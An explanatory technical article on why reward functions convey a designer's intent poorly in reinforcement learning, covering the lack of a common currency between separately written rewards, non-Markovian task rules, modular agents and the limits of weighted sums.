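# Reward functions as a way to communicate task intent: the common-currency and Markov-state problems

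## What does it mean to tell an agent its task through a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. A reward function guides the learning by assigning a number to each state the agent can be in, to each action it can take there, or to each move from one state to the next. A designer who wants a robot to fetch parcels writes such a function, and a learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Often the designer never states the task in any other form, so the numbers have to express everything the designer wants and everything the designer would find unacceptable along the way.

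Even careful designers face two problems when they specify a task through a reward function. First, rewards written for separate sub-tasks combine sensibly only if they share a unit, a "common currency", and usually they don't. Second, a reward that depends only on the present state cannot reflect earlier events, which matter in many ordinary instructions ("dry off before you plug yourself in").

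### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory so far is called the history.

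The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory after a discount for delay. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Suppose a robot is three moves from a charger. The move that reaches the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, every other move gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A five-move detour has a return of about 3.1, so the robot takes the direct route, although nobody told it to hurry. If the outcome of a move is uncertain, for example because the wheels may slip, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible trajectories weighted by their probability.

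Suppose the second move of the direct route crosses a carpet that the designer would rather keep clean. With an extra penalty of 3 for the carpet, the direct route still has a return of 3.5 and the robot drives across. With a penalty of 4, the return drops to 2.6 and the robot takes the detour. A person might take 3 and 4 to mean much the same thing. A reward affects behavior only through comparisons between sums of rewards, and the designer has to get those comparisons right without seeing most of them.

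A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier parts of the history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. Economists, psychologists and biologists treat reward as a stand-in for the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the whole history may be an unrealistic target for learning because there are so many histories. Markov rewards are also what the field uses.

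The general claim behind the practice is the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of one number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues attribute it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). To make it precise, they define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. The hypothesis then holds if, for every such preference, some reward and some discounting rule rank policies in the same order. They distinguish it from the "reward is enough" hypothesis of Silver and colleagues (2021), which is about intelligence and its abilities rather than goals.

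*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax three implicit assumptions, one of which is Sutton's claim. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers proofs that no scalar Markov reward can express some natural kinds of task, including risk-averse ones.

### What the designer has in mind and what the agent receives

Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice first decides what she wants, then writes a reward function that should lead Bob to do it. The first step raises the question of what a task is, and the second raises the question of which signal can express it to Bob. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question only. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, and she may think about her task without using numbers.

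Abel and colleagues use a standard toy problem, a grid of four cells by three with a goal in one cell and fire in another. Defining the task as reaching the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the rest. An agent that walks straight into the fire and an agent that never leaves its starting cell both fail, and Alice presumably cares which she gets. So they define a task as a set of acceptable policies, or an ordering of policies or of trajectories, and ask whether a reward can reproduce it.

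Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish the designer from the agent. They point out that the designer has her own stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's. Her preferences are about what she observes, and she sends the agent a reward that it may be unable to compute for itself.

Designers also use reward to speed up learning, which is easy to confuse with stating the task. A reward of 10 at a distant charger may define the task completely, but a robot that starts by wandering at random could take a very long time to reach the charger even once. So the designer adds, say, 0.1 for each step that shortens the distance. Abel and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work by Sorg, call such rewards "bread crumbs". They are not part of what the designer wants, and they can interfere with it. If stepping back carries no penalty, a robot can keep collecting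 them by moving back and forth. The two objections concern reward as a statement of the task, so they would still apply if learning were instantaneous.

### The robot, the lava and the water

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) has a small example that illustrates both objections. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid and senses the colours of the tiles. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it steps on a blue tile, it must then step on a brown one before going to a yellow one.

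A Markov reward works well enough for lava and chargers, since it can penalize red tiles and reward yellow ones, but the drying rule depends on the robot's history. Suppose two robots reach the same yellow tile from the same neighbouring tile, but one has stayed dry and the other has waded through water and skipped the brown tile. Their positions and last moves are identical, so a Markov reward on positions gives both robots the same reward at that moment, even though only the first has done the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues identify two missing bits of history: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has recharged while wet.

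Adjusting the tile rewards doesn't capture the rule. A penalty on blue discourages wading even when the robot would dry itself properly afterwards, which the task allows. If the designer adds an equal bonus on brown to cancel the penalty, a robot that never got wet earns the bonus for visiting brown unnecessarily.

If the map offers a dry path to a charger, a robot with a plain Markov reward may still take it and never do anything wrong. But the reward doesn't separate acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones, and this shows in the robot's behaviour once it can slip into the water or somebody sets it down there.

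### Where the two arguments come from

The first problem is that separate reward functions have no common currency. The gridworld task splits naturally into "recharge and avoid lava" and "dry off before recharging", and it would be convenient to write or learn a reward for each part and then combine them, most obviously in a weighted sum. Multiplying every number in one reward function by ten doesn't change the best behaviour under that function alone, but it makes the function's influence on the sum ten times larger. Neither function determines how it should be scaled relative to the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe combining rewards as ad hoc for many classes of reward, and they warn that a linear combination in the gridworld would lead to "wildly different behaviors" depending on the relative scales and the discount factor.

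The phrase "common currency" appears on a 2019 project poster, *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, but not in their paper. The poster is by an overlapping group, Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, for a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation to work on cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical parts. It lists the lack of a common currency, in half a line, as an example of what is wrong with reward functions.

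The 2018 paper also contains the memory argument. Reward functions are typically Markov, so they can't directly express a requirement like the drying rule. The standard fix is to add the missing information to the state. When the designer knows what is missing, the enlarged state space can stay small. Two extra bits, for example, turn each grid position into at most four states. The problem is harder when nobody knows in advance which facts about the past matter, as when a robot has to infer the task by watching a person perform it. If the robot records everything, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. With four possible moves per step, there are more than a million sequences after ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use an established name for this growth, the "curse of history".

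Neither the paper nor the poster attempts a general proof of these points. The paper raises them in its introduction to motivate a method that infers task specifications from demonstrations. In both documents, a specification is a set of acceptable trajectories. Treated as a reward, it gives 1 to any trajectory in the set and 0 to any other.

The poster adds a standard for judging ways to specify tasks. According to Ho and colleagues, a format that people and machines share should be composable, resilient to changes in the task environment, learnable and "communicatable". The list is brief, but the gridworld helps illustrate it. If the format is composable, the lava rule and the drying rule can be combined and both still hold. If it is resilient, the combined rule stays correct when somebody moves a tile. A robot should be able to learn the rule from examples, and a person should be able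 to convey it, or read it back and check it. The currency argument criticizes reward functions for composing poorly. The memory argument fits the four criteria less neatly because it concerns what a format can express, though the poster recommends Boolean specifications partly because they can express non-Markovian tasks.

The poster also shows, no doubt by accident, how easily plain English can fail to capture intent. In its version of the gridworld, a robot that enters water must go to a drying tile "eventually" and must recharge eventually. A robot that recharges while wet and dries off afterwards meets both requirements but breaks the rule in the 2018 paper. In his doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) concedes that formal specifications can also specify the wrong behaviour, and that this may be inevitable.

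### Existence, discovery and reuse

The complaint that rewards convey intent badly can mean that no suitable reward exists, that one exists but the designer can't find it, or that the designer finds one and it stops meaning the same thing when somebody uses it again. These need different evidence. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, has a formula that helps to hold them apart:

$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S\big(L(E, R),\, I\big)$$

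Here $I$ is the designer's instruction, $E$ the environment, and $L$ a learning algorithm that turns an environment and a reward into a policy. $S$ scores how well that policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The instruction is separate from the reward function, much as Alice's task is.

Whether a suitable reward exists depends on the best achievable score. The formula selects the best reward from the class the designer allows, but that reward may still be poor. If the class contains only Markov rewards on grid positions, none of them separates the trajectories that obey the drying rule from those that break it. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of their notions of task, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

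Even if a good reward function exists, a designer may not be able to find it, because the score may exist only as her own judgement. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to assign a meaningful number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, which is the common-currency problem within a single reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a reward function $r^*$ represents the designer's preferences perfectly, but that these preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy $\hat{r}$ that only approximates $r^*$. All the difficulty in this model comes from the gap between the two functions. A further difficulty arises when people give rewards in person, because MacGlashan and colleagues, whom Abel and colleagues also cite, found that such rewards tend to depend on the learner's whole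 policy rather than on its current state.

$R^{\star}$ is a solution for one environment and one learning algorithm, and it is not guaranteed to work when reused with others. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example in which a robot optimising a learned reward reaches a charger safely, but travels through lava after a single charging tile is removed. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte traces such failures to the tight coupling between an objective and the model of the world in which the agent optimises it. Adding rewards together is also a form of reuse. The recharging reward and the drying reward may each work well alone, provided that the state used for the drying reward records whether the robot is wet, but problems arise when the two are added together.

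## Why can separately written rewards not simply be added together?

Multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant leaves its own best policies unchanged, because every policy's expected return changes by the same factor. In a sum, the constant matters. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions with the same discount factor. An agent that receives both rewards maximises $J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi)$. If the author of the first function multiplies it by $c$, the agent instead maximises

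$$c\,J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi),$$

and $c$ determines how much of the second return the agent gives up to gain one unit of the first.

Suppose an animal can follow a route to some food or stay where it is. The route yields food worth 1 and carries a 0.2 chance of meeting a wolf, which gives a reward of $-k$. Staying put yields 0. The route is worth $1 - 0.2k$ on average, so the animal should take it if $k$ is below 5 and stay put if $k$ is above 5. Now suppose that one person wrote the food reward and another wrote the wolf reward. Under the wolf reward alone, the route is worth $-0.2k$, so staying put is best for any positive $k$. Testing the wolf reward by itself therefore gives the second author no reason to prefer one positive value of $k$ to another, yet that value decides whether the animal goes for the food when the two rewards are added. The threshold also depends on the first author's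 choice of scale. If the food were worth 10, the threshold would be 50.

A single author has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), which proposes a task language as an improvement on reward functions, gives the examples of a scuffed wall and a dropped fork. The designer of a household robot wants neither accident. Once she gives each a number, she has also committed herself to how many scuffed walls she would accept to avoid dropping one clean fork, a question she may never have considered. But she can at least look at both numbers together, which two authors who have never met cannot do. Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions for combining preferences in a weighted sum, but it doesn't supply the weights.

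### Agents built from modules

The problem arises in modular reinforcement learning, which splits a task with several simultaneous goals into modules. Each module has its own reward function and uses only the part of the state relevant to its goal, but all the modules share one agent, which can take only one action at a time.

The main attraction of splitting a task into modules is that each module has a smaller state space. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a bunny on a five-by-five grid. The bunny alone can be in 25 places. Adding a wolf gives 625 combinations, and adding food as well gives 15,625. A module that avoids the wolf and a module that finds food each need only 625 states.

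Each module learns action values, usually written $Q(s,a)$. An action value is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. To choose an action for the whole agent, the usual method adds up the modules' values and takes the action with the largest total:

$$Q_{\text{joint}}(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s_i, a)$$

Here $s_i$ is the part of the state that module $i$ uses. Russell and Zimdars proposed this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Simpkins and Isbell treat it as equivalent to GM-Sarsa, an algorithm Sprague and Ballard published the same year.

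Action values can be added if every module evaluates the policy that the agent as a whole is following. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the total is then exactly the value of that policy under the summed reward. The learning rule Sarsa meets this condition because it updates each module with the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, a more common rule, updates each module as if its own best action always came next. Each module's values are therefore based on more control than the module will have, and their total overstates what the agent can achieve. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy when its modules use Sarsa, but behaves worse when they use local Q-learning.

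"Globally optimal" here means optimal for the sum of the modules' rewards. If those rewards are on mismatched scales, even a perfect learner finds the best policy for a sum that nobody intended.

### What a tenfold rescaling does

Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, his doctoral thesis, works through a single decision. The wolf and the food both lie to the bunny's right. A module called FindFood gives 1 for food and −0.1 for each step without it, and a module called AvoidWolf gives −1 for meeting the wolf and, in this illustration, 0.5 for each safe step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a look ahead of a step or two, the action values are as follows. (The thesis has 0.72 where its own formula gives 0.62, a slip that doesn't affect the outcome.)

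| | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| FindFood, rewards multiplied by 10 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Sum after rescaling | 7.6 | 7.15 |

Before the rescaling, the bunny moves left and survives, but afterwards it moves right, into the wolf. FindFood still ranks the two moves in the same order, but its margin for moving right has grown from 0.18 to 1.8, which outweighs AvoidWolf's margin of 1.35 for moving left.

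The experiment in the 2019 paper rescales the rewards in the other direction. When the bunny eats, new food appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches the bunny, the bunny reappears in a new place, so the task never ends. FindFood has the same rewards as in the thesis example. AvoidWolf gives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. To compare algorithms fairly, Simpkins and Isbell use a separate score that gives 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for finding food, and 0.5 for a step on which neither happens. They pause learning at regular intervals and measure the average score per step over 1,000 test episodes. They then repeat the test with AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by ten, to imitate a programmer who swaps in a module that somebody else wrote. GM-Sarsa settles at a clearly lower score than with the original modules.

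With the original modules, the two rewards add up to 0 on an uneventful step, 1.1 when the bunny finds food and −1.1 when it meets the wolf. Dividing these sums by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives 0.5, 1 and 0, which is the score. So GM-Sarsa started with a sum that was the score in different units, leaving aside any step on which the bunny meets food and wolf together. After the rescaling, meeting the wolf subtracts as much as ten meals add, while the score still treats one meeting and one meal as equal and opposite. We should therefore expect an agent that optimises the new sum well to get a lower score. The experiment shows a change of task more than a failure of learning, and it is persuasive because the task changed even though neither module looks any different on its own.

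Published systems had mostly avoided the problem of mismatched reward scales. Simpkins and Isbell list applications of modular learning to eye movements, robot control, maintenance schedules in the petroleum industry and interactive stories, and note that in each case one team wrote all the modules and gave them comparable scales.

### An impossibility result

Perhaps a cleverer rule than addition could combine modules without knowing their scales. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no rule can do so in general. They treat the agent as a small society whose members are the modules, and the choice of an action as an election. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a founding result of social choice theory, then applies. Simpkins and Isbell summarise the conditions that a good rule ought to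 meet:

- Universality: the rule can handle any possible set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module ranks action A first, the rule selects A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the comparison between A and B doesn't depend on whether some other action C is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's action values by a positive constant doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single module gets its way every time.

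If the agent has three or more actions, as the bunny does with its four directions to move in, no rule meets all five conditions. With only two actions, a majority vote meets them all, except when there are ties.

Separately written modules need scale invariance, which is also the condition that makes compromise so difficult. To see why, suppose the animal in the earlier example has a third option, a detour. It takes longer, so the food is worth only 0.8, but the chance of meeting the wolf is only 0.05.

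| | Food | Chance of wolf | Total at $k=1$ | Total at $k=5$ | Total at $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −3 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At every value of $k$, the food reward ranks the options in the order route, detour, stay, and the wolf reward ranks them in the opposite order. But each option is best overall for some $k$, and the detour is best when $k$ is between about 1.3 and 16. Whether the detour is a sensible compromise depends on how bad a wolf is compared with a missed meal. A scale-invariant rule cannot take this into account, because it must give the same answer for all three columns.

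Rescaling each module's values so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1 before adding them means that the result no longer depends on $k$, but it breaks the independence condition. The food module gives the route 1, the detour 0.8 and staying 0, while the wolf module gives them 0, 0.75 and 1. The detour wins with 1.55 against 1 for each of the others. Now suppose the animal could also walk into the wolf's den, where there is no food and it is certain to meet the wolf. The den becomes the wolf module's worst option, so the route moves up to 0.8 on that module's scale and the detour to 0.95. The totals become 1.8 for the route and 1.75 for the detour, and the animal switches to the riskier path because of an option it would never take.

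Multiplying the values instead of adding them partly solves the problem. If all values are positive, the action with the largest product stays the same however much one author stretches a scale, so the modules don't need a common unit. But AvoidWolf has negative values, so the product fails universality. The product also needs meaningful zero points, because it depends on where each module's zero lies, and an author can shift a module's values by a constant without changing that module's own choices. The impossibility holds in full once authors may shift their scales as well as stretch them.

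The theorem rules out any method that works for every possible collection of modules and uses only their values. A single team could still write comparable modules, or a designer could supply more information.

### A separate reward for the arbitrator

Bhat and colleagues proposed dropping the non-dictatorship condition and putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge of the modules, but did not specify how it would choose among them. Simpkins and Isbell supply an algorithm, Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator is a reinforcement learner whose actions are the modules. At each step it selects one module, and the agent takes the action that this module values most. The arbitrator then receives its own reward, and every module updates its values from its own reward. Because Arbi-Q never compares one module's values with another's, rescaling a module's values does not affect which module is selected.

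In the bunny-wolf experiment, Arbi-Q scored about as well as GM-Sarsa with matched modules, and its scores did not drop when AvoidWolf's rewards grew tenfold. It learned to hand control to AvoidWolf when the wolf was near and to FindFood when the wolf was farther away.

The arbitrator's reward in that experiment was the score, which was 0 for the wolf, 1 for food and 0.5 otherwise. This reward specified from the outset that one meal offsets one meeting with the wolf, information that GM-Sarsa no longer had once the modules were rescaled. Simpkins and Isbell describe the extra reward as encoding the trade-offs between modules, and they concede that it is "not obvious" how to write it. They advise thinking of a greater good that the modules serve, such as a long life, or of the score in a video game.

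The designer therefore still has to state the trade-off, but only in one place. This makes the software easier to engineer, since someone writing a wolf module no longer needs to know how anyone else valued food. But the separate rewards still lack a common currency. If somebody adds a module for finding a mate, the designer has to revise the arbitrator's reward to set the value of mating relative to food and wolves. Otherwise, nothing in that reward will favor selecting the new module.

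A reward that ranks all outcomes correctly could also train an ordinary agent with no modules. In that case, the advantage of modules is easier learning. Even if the arbitrator uses the full state, its table of values has one entry per state and module instead of one per state and action, which halves the table for a bunny with two modules and four moves. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) gives independent support for this kind of benefit. It compared one network with a set of separate Q-learners at keeping several bodily variables in balance, and the modular agent learned from fewer samples and coped better with unfamiliar disturbances. The comparison did not test whether rewards written by different people use the same scale.

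Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Arbi-Q with neural networks on a bunny world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. They confirmed that reward scales do not affect it, but it learned slowly and settled on poor policies. They attribute this to giving one module full control. In their bunny world the predator is almost always close behind, so the agent risks death when the food module has control and goes hungry when the predator module does. A good move often serves both goals without being either module's top-ranked action, a limitation Simpkins and Isbell had already noted. Gupta and colleagues also note that the original learning curves for Arbi-Q and GM-Sarsa have different horizontal scales, which hides that Arbi-Q was slower by orders of magnitude.

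Their own method, GRACIAS, goes back to adding action values but learns a separate weight for each module in each state. It did well across a range of mismatched scales, while GM-Q, the Q-learning version of the additive method, was unstable and did worse on many of them. But GRACIAS also learns its weights from a global reward that the designer provides. In the tests with mismatched scales, a standard deep learner without modules eventually found solutions of similar quality using the same global reward.

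Gupta and colleagues searched over possible reward scales and called a setting "comparable" if GM-Q could then match the standard learner. They therefore needed a reward for the whole task to find out whether the rewards for its parts shared a common currency.

### When learned values do combine

In some restricted settings, an agent can combine what it has learned for separate tasks and come with a guarantee. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, work with agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness:

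$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ instead of always taking the highest-valued one, so the values show how good the alternatives are as well as which action is best.

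To make a robot do X and Y, Haarnoja and colleagues average the action values learned for each task. The average isn't generally the correct value function for the averaged reward, because each set of values was learned as if the robot would pursue only that task from then on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they say, nothing guarantees that the average is close to the correct function. With the entropy bonus, they prove that the loss from using the average has an upper bound that depends on how much the two original policies differ. The combined policy is close to optimal if the original policies agree, or if each favors no particular action where the other strongly favors one. They used the method to make a robot arm stack Lego blocks while avoiding a tower of other blocks.

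Stacking and avoiding a tower conflict little. The bound is weakest when two tasks conflict strongly, as food and the wolf do, and those are the cases in which the trade-off matters most. The theorem also takes the averaged reward as the target, so if one author's numbers are ten times too large, the robot comes provably close to the optimum of an average that gives that author's task too much weight.

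With an entropy bonus, a designer can notice a change in reward scale by looking at one module alone, because multiplying its reward by ten without changing $\alpha$ makes its policy less random. But that randomness depends on how large the reward is relative to the bonus. A designer can like the amount of randomness in two separate policies without having decided how to weigh meeting a wolf against eating a meal.

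Earlier work by Todorov combines rewards with a soft maximum, a smooth version of taking the larger of two numbers. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the result as "X or Y", since the agent needs to achieve only one of the tasks. This method also depends on the rewards sharing a scale. If two goals are worth 1 and 0.8, an agent may reasonably pursue whichever is nearer. Multiplying the second reward by ten makes the goals worth 1 and 8, and the agent will then travel a long way past the first to reach the second.

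Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, get exact composition by restricting the rewards much more severely. All tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic moves. Every task ends when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of goal states, and the rewards may differ between tasks only at those goals. The full algebra also requires each goal to have one of two rewards, a high one if it counts as success and a low one if it doesn't, and these two values are the same for all tasks.

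Logical operations on tasks then become simple operations on rewards. "A or B" takes the larger of the two rewards at each goal, "A and B" takes the smaller, and "not A" swaps the high and low rewards. Averaging the rewards would be wrong for "A and B". If one task is to reach the left side of an area and the other is to reach the bottom, the average gives a partial reward for ending at the top left, although only the bottom left satisfies both.

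Ordinary action values don't contain enough information to combine tasks in this way. If the nearest goal for each task is one that the other task rejects, neither set of values reflects a more distant goal that both accept. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn an extended value function, which records how well it would do by heading for each goal. They prove that taking the larger or smaller of two extended values gives exactly the optimal values for the combined task, so the agent needs no further training. In a grid of four rooms, the agent learned only "reach a top room" and "reach a left room". Logical combinations of these two tasks cover all 16 possible sets of acceptable rooms.

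The algebra assumes a common currency by requiring every author to use the same two terminal rewards. It can't represent the choice between food and the wolf, because its moves are deterministic, which rules out a 0.2 chance of an outcome, and two terminal rewards aren't enough to include $k$. The designer can require the top left room but can't say that the agent should prefer the top room unless the left one is much closer. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their method still gave optimal or nearly optimal policies in experiments that broke the assumptions, with random slips and with rewards along the way, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

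Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) show in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that, in a deterministic environment, two tasks determine every optimal extended value function. All goals count as success in the first task, and none do in the second. For any other task, the agent can take the values for accepted goals from the first and the values for rejected goals from the second. Learning more base tasks brought no improvement in their experiments. Composing tasks here means combining sets of goals, so nobody has to weigh one goal against another. They also give a counterexample for environments in which moves have uncertain results. There, the two tasks may not be enough, and combining tasks optimally may require a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

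## Can fixed weights express the trade-off that the designer intends?

Suppose a single designer writes both the food reward and the wolf reward, measures them in one unit and picks a weight for each, so that the agent receives $w_1R_1 + w_2R_2$ at every step. Researchers call this linear scalarisation because it turns several rewards into one number (a scalar) by taking a weighted sum (a linear combination). The method is convenient, and a theorem shows that, under a few plausible conditions, any combination of preferences has to be a weighted sum. But fixed weights generally can't express some instructions a designer may want to give a robot, such as to favour whichever of two households is worse off, or to scuff a wall on no more than one trip in twenty.

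### Why a combination might have to be a weighted sum

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising an expected value. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates their axioms for reinforcement learning. The options are the possible futures that follow from a policy, and gambles between such futures. For any options $p$, $q$ and $r$, the axioms are:

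- Asymmetry: someone who prefers $p$ to $q$ does not also prefer $q$ to $p$.
- Negative transitivity: someone who doesn't prefer $p$ to $q$, and doesn't prefer $q$ to $r$, doesn't prefer $p$ to $r$ either.
- Independence: someone who prefers $p$ to $q$ also prefers a gamble between $p$ and $r$ to the same gamble with $q$ in place of $p$.
- Continuity: if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is better than a certain $q$, and some other gamble between them is worse.

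The first two axioms together give a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function $V$ gives each option a number and the person always prefers the higher expected number. The preferences determine $V$ except for its unit and its zero point.

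The axioms also suggest a way to find an exchange rate from a single judgement about food and wolves together. Let a meal be worth 1, going hungry 0 and meeting the wolf $-k$. If the designer is indifferent between going hungry for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a meal and a 0.2 chance of meeting the wolf, then $0.8 - 0.2k = 0$, so $k$ is 4.

The economist John Harsanyi applied the axioms to groups in 1955. Suppose that each individual's preferences satisfy them, that the group's combined preferences do too, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. This last condition is Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then gives

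$$V_{\Sigma}(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p),$$

where $V_i$ is the value function of individual $i$, $V_\Sigma$ is that of the combination, and $c$ and the weights $w_i$ are constants. The "individuals" can equally be the separate objectives of one designer.

Because of Pareto indifference, the combined value depends only on the individual values. If a fair coin decides between two options, each individual's value for the toss is halfway between their values for the two options, because it is an expected value. The same is true of the combined value. So the rule that turns individual values into a combined value preserves midpoints, and for other probabilities it preserves the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

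The theorem is consistent with the result that modules can't be combined without knowing their scales, because the weights contain that information. But the theorem doesn't specify how to choose the weights. One designer may weight a wolf as heavily as four meals and another as heavily as forty, and both combinations meet every condition.

The theorem allows negative weights because Pitis deliberately uses the weak condition of Pareto indifference, so that a group may count a sociopath's preferences negatively. Positive weights need a further axiom, that the combination ranks one option above another whenever all the individuals do. Pitis also points out that the theorem assumes shared probabilities, so the result can fail if one author thinks wolves are common and another thinks they are rare. The weights are the same in every state and under every policy, so the combination can't count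 food more heavily in some places than in others unless the food objective already does so.

### What a single Markov reward can rank

Harsanyi's theorem concerns values of whole futures. To turn such a value into rewards paid step by step, one needs further axioms about time, which Bowling and colleagues examine. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from the other end. They take an environment with several reward functions and any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Then they ask whether one Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, produces the same ranking. They prove that if any such reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards will do:

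$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

A rule that isn't equivalent to fixed weights has no Markov reward. The proof uses the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. The expected return under any Markov reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the counts. A return that depends on the counts only through $J_1, \dots, J_k$ must therefore be linear in $J_1, \dots, J_k$ too. Skalse and Abate compare the result to Harsanyi's theorem but note that it doesn't simply follow from it. Harsanyi's version assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every possible gamble over them, while an agent can produce only the gambles that some policy generates.

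Three natural rules fail the test:

- Maximising the worst-off objective, or max-min, ranks policies by their lowest return. No Markov reward gives this ranking unless one objective has the lowest return under every policy.
- Strict priority compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. This fails whenever at least two of the rewards differ in a way that matters, meaning that neither is constant across policies and they rank policies neither identically nor in exactly opposite order.
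- A constraint maximises one return among the policies that reach a threshold on another. This fails too, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Fixed weights cannot express strict priority, such as safety first and speed second. If the designer gives safety a weight of 1,000 and speed a weight of 1, the agent will still accept a loss of 0.001 in safety for anything more than one extra unit of speed. A larger weight on safety only makes the acceptable loss smaller. Strict priority violates the continuity axiom, because the slightest chance of a gain in safety outranks any certain gain in speed.

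Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies, because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and the reward must therefore rank mediocre ones correctly too. If only the best policy matters, strict priority for safety is easier to express. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap in safety between them, and a large enough weight on safety makes the right policy rank first. The required weight depends on that gap, and therefore on the environment.

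If the designer can say in advance which action she wants in every state, a Markov reward that gives 0 for that action and −1 for any other always makes her chosen policy the best one. But a designer who can write this reward has already solved the problem that she wanted the agent to solve.

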